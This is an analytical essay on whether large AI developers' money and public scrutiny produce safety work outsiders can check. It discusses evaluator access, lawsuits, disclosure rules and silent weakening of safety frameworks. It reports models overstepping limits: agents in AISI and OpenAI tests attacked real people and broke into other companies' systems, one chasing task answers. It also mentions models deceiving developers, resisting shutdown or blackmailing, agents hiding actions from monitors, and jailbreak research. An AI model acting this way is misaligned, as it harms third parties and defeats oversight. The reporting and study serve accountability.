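The White House study's findings suggest that having an advanced model matters more than having money. Apple, Nvidia and IBM had plenty of money but no model among the most advanced, and the researchers found no published safety evaluations from any of them. Anthropic had such a model and roughly 940 employees, and did publish evaluations, although it had also raised billions of dollars from investors.

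## Whether large budgets produce safety work that outsiders can check

Large developers can afford safety work, and several of them do a lot of it. But the public benefits in the way the capacity argument suggests only if a developer spends some of its money on safety, finishes the work, publishes it and lets outsiders check it. Outsiders can see how much money a publicly listed developer has, but rarely how much of it goes to safety. They have checked only a small part of the results, mostly with the developer's permission.

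### Money and staff

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised 141 billion dollars before its stock-market listing and still had about 131 billion on hand. It can't spend all of this freely, because its long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, come to 900.9 billion dollars by Mint's count. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that the company spent 8.95 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At that rate, 1% of a year of such spending would be about 179 million dollars, or 60% of Midjourney's reported revenue for 2024.

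Even audited accounts don't show how much a developer spends on safety. US accounting rules require a listed company to report its research and development costs, but not to separate safety research from the rest. Deciding what to count would also be hard, because some work serves both purposes. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could describe this work as either safety research or product development.

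Staff numbers are a little more informative. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic first moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. In November 2026 it said it was moving more than 100 others. That is only about 2% of its workforce, but it would be most of the staff at Midjourney. However, the announcement doesn't give the total number of employees who work on safety.

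A large workforce does not guarantee a safety team. xAI has at least a thousand employees, but the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. The institute found safety work at Alibaba in both the team that builds the Qwen models and the wider security team.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and alignment researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, spread over the four years.

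This promise was smaller than it sounded because OpenAI was acquiring computing power quickly. If it set aside a fifth of its 2023 capacity for the team and its total capacity then tripled every year, the team's share would fall to about 7% after one year and to less than 1% after three. OpenAI also did not explain in the announcement when the team would get the computing power or how outsiders could check.

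The team did publish some research. In December 2023 it released a paper, with code, on whether a weak model such as GPT-2 could supervise a much stronger one such as GPT-4. OpenAI also launched a $10 million grant programme for outside researchers.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* later reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to getting 20%. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the magazine that departures had cut the number of people working on the long-term safety of advanced AI from about 30 to about 16.

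OpenAI was already one of the best-funded AI developers, so this case counts heavily against the assumption that safety research will get funded once a company has enough money. The team had to compete for chips with products that made money, and the public learned of the problem only because people left and talked about it. OpenAI could in principle still keep the promise through other teams, since the four years end in mid-2027, but the promise is of little use to outsiders if they cannot measure whether the company has kept it.

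A developer could make such a promise measurable without publishing its exact computing capacity. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies disclose what share of their internal computing goes to models doing sensitive work such as AI research. If even that share would reveal too much about strategy, the developer could publish a rough summary and give the details to auditors or regulators in confidence. The paper's example disclosures do not include the share of computing used for safety, but the same method would work for it.

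### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and, according to Mathur, found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

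Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for training or will see the day it begins, but notes that the company had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The disclosure is a good reason to believe the delay is real. It doesn't help much in judging whether the safety work is good enough, because Anthropic decides that for itself.

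Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run probably had little effect on how soon dangerous AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a median effect of only two to three days, or roughly 5% to 7% of the delay (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic continued its other research during the delay, so it could keep improving its methods. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

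Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company keeps doing it, with a median delay of about two weeks to the full automation of AI research and about four weeks to the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result is not independent confirmation. In their analysis, the effect is limited because researchers can keep using their current best model, which is only slightly worse.

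The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, so it was likely to find six weeks inadequate. Its estimate also covers only timing, while Anthropic said it aimed to make the next model safer. If the extra staff prevented a theft of the model's weights, the delay could be worth far more than three days.

The delay does not seem to have been very expensive. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although Tech Trenches notes that an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it. Anthropic had also released new models three weeks earlier. A small developer that needed its next model to attract investors might find it much harder to wait six weeks. A large budget helps in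 this respect, although Amodei still considered six weeks substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Published research and incident reports

Large companies publish a lot of safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five large developers and six US universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. Of these, 1,178 (about one in eight) dealt with safety or reliability. The companies increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. The study did not include small developers, so it cannot show whether larger ones publish more. Its count also leaves out results that companies chose not to publish.

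Developers have also begun to publish reports of misbehaviour by their own models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to the company's 30 July report of three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A later Anthropic assessment covers four such incidents. An outside partner had built all the tests, and a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, although they had been told they were in a simulation.

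Anthropic looked for other cases by having Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged. Claude found none of similar or greater severity. A person reading one transcript a minute would need about 77 working years to read them all. A developer with a lot of computing power can run such a search, but outsiders cannot repeat it without the transcripts.

Smaller companies can report such behaviour too. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google as developers that had recently disclosed it.

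### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, uncovered one of the most serious incidents. In July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. Each model worked as an agent, taking many steps on its own to find protected information in a simulated computer network. The developers' cybersecurity filters were off and the agents had internet access, because AISI wanted to measure the models' full capabilities.

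In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These percentages are not reliable estimates of how often each model would misbehave, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used.

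In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI also disclosed its own mistakes. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the agent's intended scope. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and AISI had no system for monitoring the test in real time. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Design mistakes do not fully explain what happened, because Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

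AISI and Anthropic published further analyses in October. AISI replayed the situation and edited the model's notes to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express reports that this did not lower the rate of attacks, and that the model would agree an attack was harmful and then carry it out. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the episode, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% is higher than the 21% in the original test partly because the replays started when the agent was already well into the task.

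The two analyses are a good example of safety work that outsiders can check, because a public body and the developer studied the same behaviour separately and both found a serious problem. Anthropic also said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but the test could not confirm this. This claim calls for some caution because Charnock and colleagues mention that a researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

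The British government funds AISI, so it does not need Anthropic's money, but it relies on voluntary agreements with developers for access to advanced models. For example, AISI tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 before its release, which it could not have done without Anthropic's help.

### What small organisations can do

Some safety work is probably beyond most small developers, which could not move a hundred people to safety projects or easily build separate computing clusters for sensitive models. Charnock and colleagues note that some of the hardest tests of AI agents need significant computing infrastructure and careful choices of method. A small developer may also lack a model advanced enough to show the behaviour it wants to study.

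But cost is a poor excuse for much of what small developers leave out. The Future of Life Institute, for example, found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai, and setting one up costs very little.

Small independent groups have done important safety work on modest budgets, especially when they could use models already public. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, used models with open weights to develop automated attacks on safeguards. The attacks also worked, to varying degrees, on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 2024, Apollo Research, a small British organisation, tested six leading models and found that five would deceive or work against their developers in at least one of its scenarios.

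Apollo has also helped developers learn about unreleased models. In 2025 it advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because the model deceived people too often. The public knows this because Anthropic included the advice in the model's system card.

Outside groups need much less money than a developer because they do not have to train the model they study. Their main difficulty is access, since they can learn little from a public model about how a company monitors its own agents or how quickly its research is advancing.

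### Access on the developer's terms

METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each placed one researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which only a broad summary was made public.

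In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems, along with company laptops and office space. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower levels of access with different terms.

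| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood | One researcher from each, accompanied on site | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions | CNA |
| Anthropic, highest level (METR) | Six people, close to employee access | Anthropic can redact certain kinds of information, and METR can explain and criticise the redactions | CNA; UA.News |
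| Anthropic, middle level | More information than the lowest level | No approval needed | UA.News |
| Anthropic, lowest level (SecureBio and others) | Narrow reviews | Anthropic's permission needed | UA.News |

The first major result of the METR arrangement shows how much its terms matter. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to WPXI, it estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything in this assessment that wasn't already public, although three weeks earlier it had announced much narrower categories for redaction. The company said it wanted to remove confidential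 information that could help other developers move faster.

METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important kinds of evidence it had to leave out. So readers know that an outside group has seen the evidence, but they can't check its reasoning. This is considerably better than relying on Anthropic's word, if METR is competent and independent.

Six people also cannot examine much of a company with 5,300 employees. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that they will spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of them.

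OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the leading developers and suggests that protecting intellectual property makes full access expensive and annoying even for a well-intentioned company.

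Evaluators can reduce their financial dependence on developers more easily than their dependence on access. As of 2025, METR relied on donations and took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although companies had given it free access to models and credits for running them. Even an evaluator with no financial ties must worry that a developer will not invite it back after a critical report. METR, Redwood and AISI have all published unwelcome findings despite this risk. But outsiders cannot know which investigations an evaluator decided not to propose or a developer refused.

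## Whether public scrutiny changes what large developers do

Unlike the evaluators who work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, journalists, courts and regulators can investigate a developer without an invitation. They focus on a few well-known companies and have sometimes won quick changes, but the most important legal cases are too recent to have produced results. Meanwhile, four of the most closely watched developers have weakened their promises to pause development if their models become too dangerous.

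### The press

Reporters write mostly about developers with famous products. One of the quickest results of public scrutiny was Anthropic's decision to stop hiding its restriction on Fable 5. *Fortune*'s 2024 story about OpenAI's Superalignment team, which OpenAI had already dissolved, had less effect.

One likely reason for the difference is how much each company had to give up. Anthropic gave up very little by telling users about the restriction, whereas OpenAI could have earned a lot of money from the chips it had promised to safety research. Two cases are too few to show that companies give way only when they lose little by it, but they are a reason to ask what a company gave up before counting its response as a success for scrutiny.

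Safety rankings also bring press coverage. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". His evidence was that more than half of the companies had answered the survey, and he has an obvious interest in saying it has influence.

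### Courts

On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026) calls this the most significant coordinated action by states against an AI company. The attorneys general accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and of creating a public nuisance. They allege that the chatbot reinforces delusions and helps users plan violence. The Associated Press article *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) reports that they also accuse it of giving dangerous medical advice. Florida had filed the first such suit in June.

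The states want penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works. They also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values. Such an order would go far beyond child safety and restrict research that the leading developers consider essential to staying competitive.

According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, OpenAI answered that it had introduced protections for different age groups and would keep improving them. Some of those protections may be a response to earlier lawsuits by families, but the company also had other reasons to add them. The states' claims are still allegations, and *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) described them that way seven weeks after the states filed.

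Large developers are attractive targets for lawsuits, but small companies get sued too. The mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself sued Character.ai, which makes chatbots that play characters. About a year later, in November 2025, the company stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This was a bigger concession than Anthropic's over Fable, because Character.ai gave up part of its core product for a whole group of users.

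### Regulators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. In October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas ran to 50 pages, and later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at several companies it did not name, as Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* reports.

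The FTC meets even a strict version of Bovens's definition of a forum because it can compel answers and take a company to court. But by the end of October, the investigation had widened without producing a public finding, and the public does not normally see what a company hands over in such an investigation.

Other parts of the US government have changed Anthropic's conduct much faster. In June 2026, the Department of Commerce restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched them off for every customer to be sure it complied. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the government later lifted the restrictions. In February, the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Department of Defense had labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

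These actions show that a government can impose large consequences on a trillion-dollar company within days. They are weaker evidence of public accountability, which also requires the government to explain what the company did wrong and let it respond. A government could use the same powers against a developer that had displeased it but done nothing wrong.

### Employees

In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, AI company employees asked the US government to help slow AI development. They argued that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One stored version of the letter had 1,171 signatures.

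A letter with this many signatures requires large workforces. Midjourney, with 163 employees, could not produce one alone, but staff at small developers can join an industry-wide campaign. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms* reports that people from Mistral and Thinking Machines, a young American developer, also signed.

Company leaders also signed the letter, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and it contained no requests to the companies themselves. The signatories disagreed about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes an OpenAI researcher who worried about excessive rules and a Google employee who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode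 AI, had helped organise the letter.

The letter's immediate result was a set of statements. OpenAI agreed that developers might need to pace their work, and Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October prospectus as still making most slowing conditional on what the rest of the industry does. Anthropic did delay one training run by six weeks, but nothing shows that the letter caused this, and many of the people who could order a delay already agreed with the letter.

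Employees probably have more influence when they reveal something their managers want to keep quiet, as former OpenAI employees did about the Superalignment team. One or two people can apply this kind of pressure, so a small developer can face it too.

### Investors

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 created the most durable new duties among these cases. The company must now file annual and quarterly reports, and its chief executive and finance chief must certify the financial information in them. It must also report certain events, often within four business days. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's guide *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024) gives examples of these events, including major contracts, a change of accountant and the departure of a director, but none that concern the safety of a company's products.

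The disclosure rule closest to AI safety covers cybersecurity. According to Hunton's *SEC Finalizes Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements*, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning important to investors. The theft of a leading model's weights would very likely qualify. It's less clear that a company would have to report its own model breaking into someone else's computers, because the rule mainly covers threats to the company's own systems.

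Materiality also works against the idea that larger companies must tell the public more. A safety failure that cost 50 million dollars would equal about a sixth of Midjourney's reported revenue for 2024, but 0.15% of Anthropic's for the first nine months of 2026. Investors also care about reputation and legal risk, so materiality doesn't depend only on how the immediate cost compares with revenue. But as a company grows, it can more easily call a failure of a given size immaterial, even though the harm to the people affected is the same.

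The listing has revealed financial information that Anthropic could otherwise have kept private. The company left its table of contractual obligations blank in its confidential drafts and its first public filing, then filled it in on 2 November with obligations of 895.4 billion dollars. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* treats such changes as possible signs of pressure from the commission, though they can have other causes. Days after the listing, another filing showed that Dario Amodei and the company's president, Daniela Amodei, had each sold shares worth about 280 million dollars, according to HotNews.ro's *Răsturnare rapidă de situație în cazul Anthropic*.

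Anthropic's prospectus covers risk in much more detail than how well the company controls it. Of its 335 pages, 93 describe risks, including models that resist shutdown or blackmail people to avoid it. Anthropic also concedes that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them properly, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Long risk sections are normal, partly because a warning makes it harder for investors to claim later that the company misled them. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus still plays down the danger and mentions existential risk only briefly.

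#### Whether shareholders will ask for safety

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, hopes shareholders will become a powerful group demanding safer practices. In *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (The Korea Times, 2026), Zhang points out that accidents and lawsuits can destroy the value of people's pensions. Zhang proposes a safety version of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that makes managers assess their financial controls and often requires an auditor to check them. An AI developer would have to do the same for its most important safety controls.

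Such audits would cover what ordinary securities law does not. Without them, investors may press for speed just as easily as for safety. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI. Unhappy shareholders also have limited power, because the founders can outvote them on most matters. Jarvis (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* that the company warns its structure may make directors hard to replace.

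Listing triggers these duties, but a company can grow very large without listing. US law requires an unlisted company to start reporting once it has more than $10 million in assets and at least 2,000 registered shareholders (or 500 who do not meet a test of wealth or expertise), but employees who got their shares through a pay plan do not count. *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025) complained that OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore raise vast sums while disclosing less than listed companies. Anthropic has since listed, and OpenAI is preparing to.

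In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting listed companies publish interim results every six months instead of every quarter, as National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026) explains. This was still a proposal in late November. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) argues that the SEC has overstated the proposal's benefits and understated its harms.

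### Whether attention follows size or users

Anthropic is larger than OpenAI by revenue and market value, but OpenAI has far more users. The eight states sued OpenAI, although Anthropic would have been the more obvious target if attention followed revenue.

A letter that 42 attorneys general sent in December 2025 also suggests that a developer's users matter more than the size of its staff. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* names nine of the companies that received it, including Google, Meta and Microsoft but also Character.ai and Replika, two much smaller companies that offer companion chatbots. Amazon and IBM are not among the nine, although each has more staff than most of the others combined. The attorneys general cited at least six deaths linked to chatbots, so what people use a product for probably matters as well as how many use it.

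Training compute is a better guide than user numbers to who faced export restrictions, since these applied to two of Anthropic's most advanced models. The FTC asked both companies about safety incidents, which have also mostly involved advanced models. Securities rules apply when a company decides to sell shares to the public. Headcount does not explain who was targeted in any of these cases, though it does affect how many employees could speak out.

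A small company with a popular and risky product can face serious public scrutiny before it grows large, which partly supports the visibility argument. But large companies that sell AI mainly to other businesses can escape much of this attention, as can any model with no outside users.

### Models kept inside the company

Developers use some of their most capable models internally before release, or without ever releasing them. While a model is used only internally, outsiders cannot test it and there are no outside users to complain about it. Charnock and colleagues argue that policymakers and the public cannot judge the risks of such models well because they know so little about how companies use them.

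The public learned about one of OpenAI's internal models because it helped break into another company's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on hacking tasks, with some of their safeguards reduced. The models found an unknown flaw in the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to look for the answers to the tasks. The Indian Express reports that the incident lasted four days and also affected another company, Modal Labs.

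OpenAI disclosed the incident, but it would have been hard to hide for long, since other companies were the victims. If an internal model sabotaged its own developer's research, there would be no outside victims to reveal it. Charnock and colleagues also note that admitting that its models work with little human oversight might bring a developer unwelcome scrutiny. Scrutiny can therefore give a company a reason to say less about those models.

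Some developers disclose risks before something goes wrong. Anthropic, for example, published detailed test results for its Mythos model before releasing it, including a large jump in hacking ability, though the company chose what to publish and when.

### Promises that developers weakened

Large developers appear to have retreated from some of their best-known safety promises, which suggests that public scrutiny does not strongly constrain them. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached dangerous thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

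These four companies also received the four highest overall grades in the index. They are among the most visible developers, so visibility did not stop them from weakening their promises to pause. But a company could only weaken such a promise if it had made one, and four of the five lower-ranked companies had no published safety framework.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examines whether developers tell readers what they have changed in their safety frameworks. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks, along with any explanations the companies had published for their revisions. Seven of the twelve had published more than one version. Zhu broke these documents into individual commitments and traced 710 of them across twelve revisions.

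A change counted as material if it altered, for example, who had to act, what triggered the duty or how strong the duty was. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Six developers had explained the revisions Zhu traced, which contained 392 material changes. The companies clearly announced 140 of these. For another 134, they mentioned the commitment or its general subject but not how it had changed. They did not mention the remaining 118 at all.

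Of the changes, 64% were silent if an announcement has to be clear, and 30% if a vague one is enough. The table adds up Zhu's counts for each company.

| Developer | Material changes | Clearly announced | Partly announced | Not mentioned | Share not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% |
| Anthropic | 165 | 63 | 63 | 39 | 62% |
| Google DeepMind | 59 | 22 | 21 | 16 | 63% |
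| Meta | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% |
| Naver | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% |
| Microsoft | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% |
| xAI | 88 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 100% |

Zhu leaves xAI out of the main result because xAI published no explanations. Including it would raise the share without a clear announcement from 64% to 71%. The table also omits five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every change. But Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, in which 58 of the 86 material changes lacked a clear announcement.

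Companies with more employees did no better. OpenAI and Anthropic were clearer than Google, Meta and Microsoft, which have many times as many employees. But xAI, which is also much smaller than those three, explained nothing, so smaller companies did not consistently do better either.

Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies failed to clearly announce 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Google DeepMind, for example, removed a specific figure from one of its thresholds for AI that speeds up research, while telling readers that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

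These results call for caution, partly because Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Claude models did the first pass and most of the checks, and they often disagreed about whether an announcement was clear or only partial. Grouping changes by section lowers the silent share from 64% to 49%. The counts also treat a minor clause and a central safeguard alike, and a company may have good reasons to drop a rule that does not work. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, because changelog writers may simply describe the parts of the revision they care about most.

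Even clear disclosure did not necessarily hold a company to its promise. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening commitments that had applied regardless of what its competitors did. Readers could criticise the decision but could not reverse it. California's disclosure law does not seem to have made companies more forthcoming about revisions so far. The share of revisions made silently was 60% before the law took effect and 67% afterwards, although each figure covers only a handful of revisions.

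### Lobbying

Large developers can also respond to scrutiny by trying to influence the rules. In 2024, Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000, according to lobbying filings. Meta's total covers many subjects besides AI, such as privacy and children's use of social media. The figures also predate most of the growth in AI companies' revenue and in the political fight over AI, so they probably understate what OpenAI and Anthropic spend now.

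Lobbying spending rises with revenue among these companies, but not in proportion. Meta spent about 14 times as much as OpenAI on revenue more than 40 times as large. This is consistent with a basic lobbying operation being partly a fixed cost, which a very small developer may be unable to afford.

In lobbying filings, companies must list the bills and subjects they lobbied on, but not whether they wanted a bill to pass. Anthropic publicly supported California's SB 53, for example, while other companies have opposed state regulation. Counting both as the same kind of influence would obscure whether a company was seeking a disclosure requirement or trying to avoid one.

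### Small developers

Zhu's study has no equivalent for small developers, many of which have no safety framework to revise. The lawsuit against Character.ai and the letter from the attorneys general show that small companies can attract attention after someone has been hurt, but not how often such companies break promises or conceal problems that nobody has noticed.

A lack of bad news about a developer is not evidence that it behaves well. Suppose every developer has a 10% chance of a serious lapse each year, and outsiders discover 80% of lapses at large developers but only 5% at small ones. The public record would then show lapses at 8% of large developers and 0.5% of small ones each year, so small developers would look 16 times safer despite having the same lapse rate.

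The same problem affects comparisons among large companies. Anthropic has disclosed many incidents and lets outsiders examine its systems, so it gives critics more to write about than a company that discloses nothing. Punishing developers only for problems that become public may lead them to disclose fewer.

### One developer or several

If scrutiny has trouble constraining several large developers, a government might find it easier to constrain fewer of them. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, examines the extreme case, in which Western countries combine all their AGI efforts into one project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can.

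#### Competition

A single project would have no Western competitor to beat, so it would have less reason to cut corners on safety. Forethought expects this benefit but doubts it would be large. Teams within the project might still race each other, and a government could reduce the pressure on several companies by regulating them. Companies also compete in useful ways, such as publishing safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

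The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Combining Western computing power could increase the American lead and leave more time to slow down later. But China might respond by combining its own projects, and the Western project might become slow and bureaucratic. If politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they might find it harder to pause at a dangerous moment.

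The evidence since 2024 is mixed but gives some support to worries about competition between companies. *Pacing the Frontier* described intense pressure not to slow down alone, and four leading developers have weakened their promises to pause. Forethought acknowledged that regulation might fail to control this racing. If it fails, the case for a single project becomes stronger.

#### Mutual scrutiny

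Competitors have the expertise to recognise each other's mistakes and a commercial reason to point them out. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. A single project would remove this check. Forethought is particularly worried that someone could secretly train an AI system to serve a small group, because fewer independent experts would be able to discover it.

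The first few competitors probably provide most of the benefit. If each rival had an independent 20% chance of exposing a serious abuse, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 59% with four rivals and 87% with nine. Each additional rival would help less, while a government agency would have to spread its staff across every new developer. This favours having a few developers rather than one or hundreds, provided the rivals do not agree to stay quiet about problems they share.

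#### Security

One project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them, probably with direct help from the US government. But it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign governments might attack it sooner and with more effort. A very large project could even be more exposed than several smaller ones if it had more employees and buildings than they had combined.

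Forethought thinks a single project's model weights would probably be harder to steal, but is unsure whether this would outweigh the stronger motive to steal them. It suggests that the government could instead provide or require strong security at several companies. Its researchers say they are not security experts and list this as one of the ways they could be wrong.

#### Concentration of power

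Forethought's main objection is that a single project would have far more power than any one of several competitors. The project could keep its best systems to itself, because no rival would be selling something similar. It would also work more closely with the US government than several companies could, partly because senior officials have limited time.

A government's reliance on a developer is a serious problem for the claim that fewer developers are easier to oversee. An agency might find it easier to inspect a single project, but its inspectors would work for the same government that relied on the project for military and economic strength. Public accountability depends on outsiders, and a closer partnership would make the government less independent of the project.

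Supporters of a single project can reply that its designers could limit its powers by restricting its lobbying, requiring it to publish risk assessments, or letting many companies adapt and sell its models. Forethought accepts that this would help but considers such rules less reliable than competition. A company with rivals must sell good products to survive, while a project with enormous power might ignore a rule or persuade the government to drop it.

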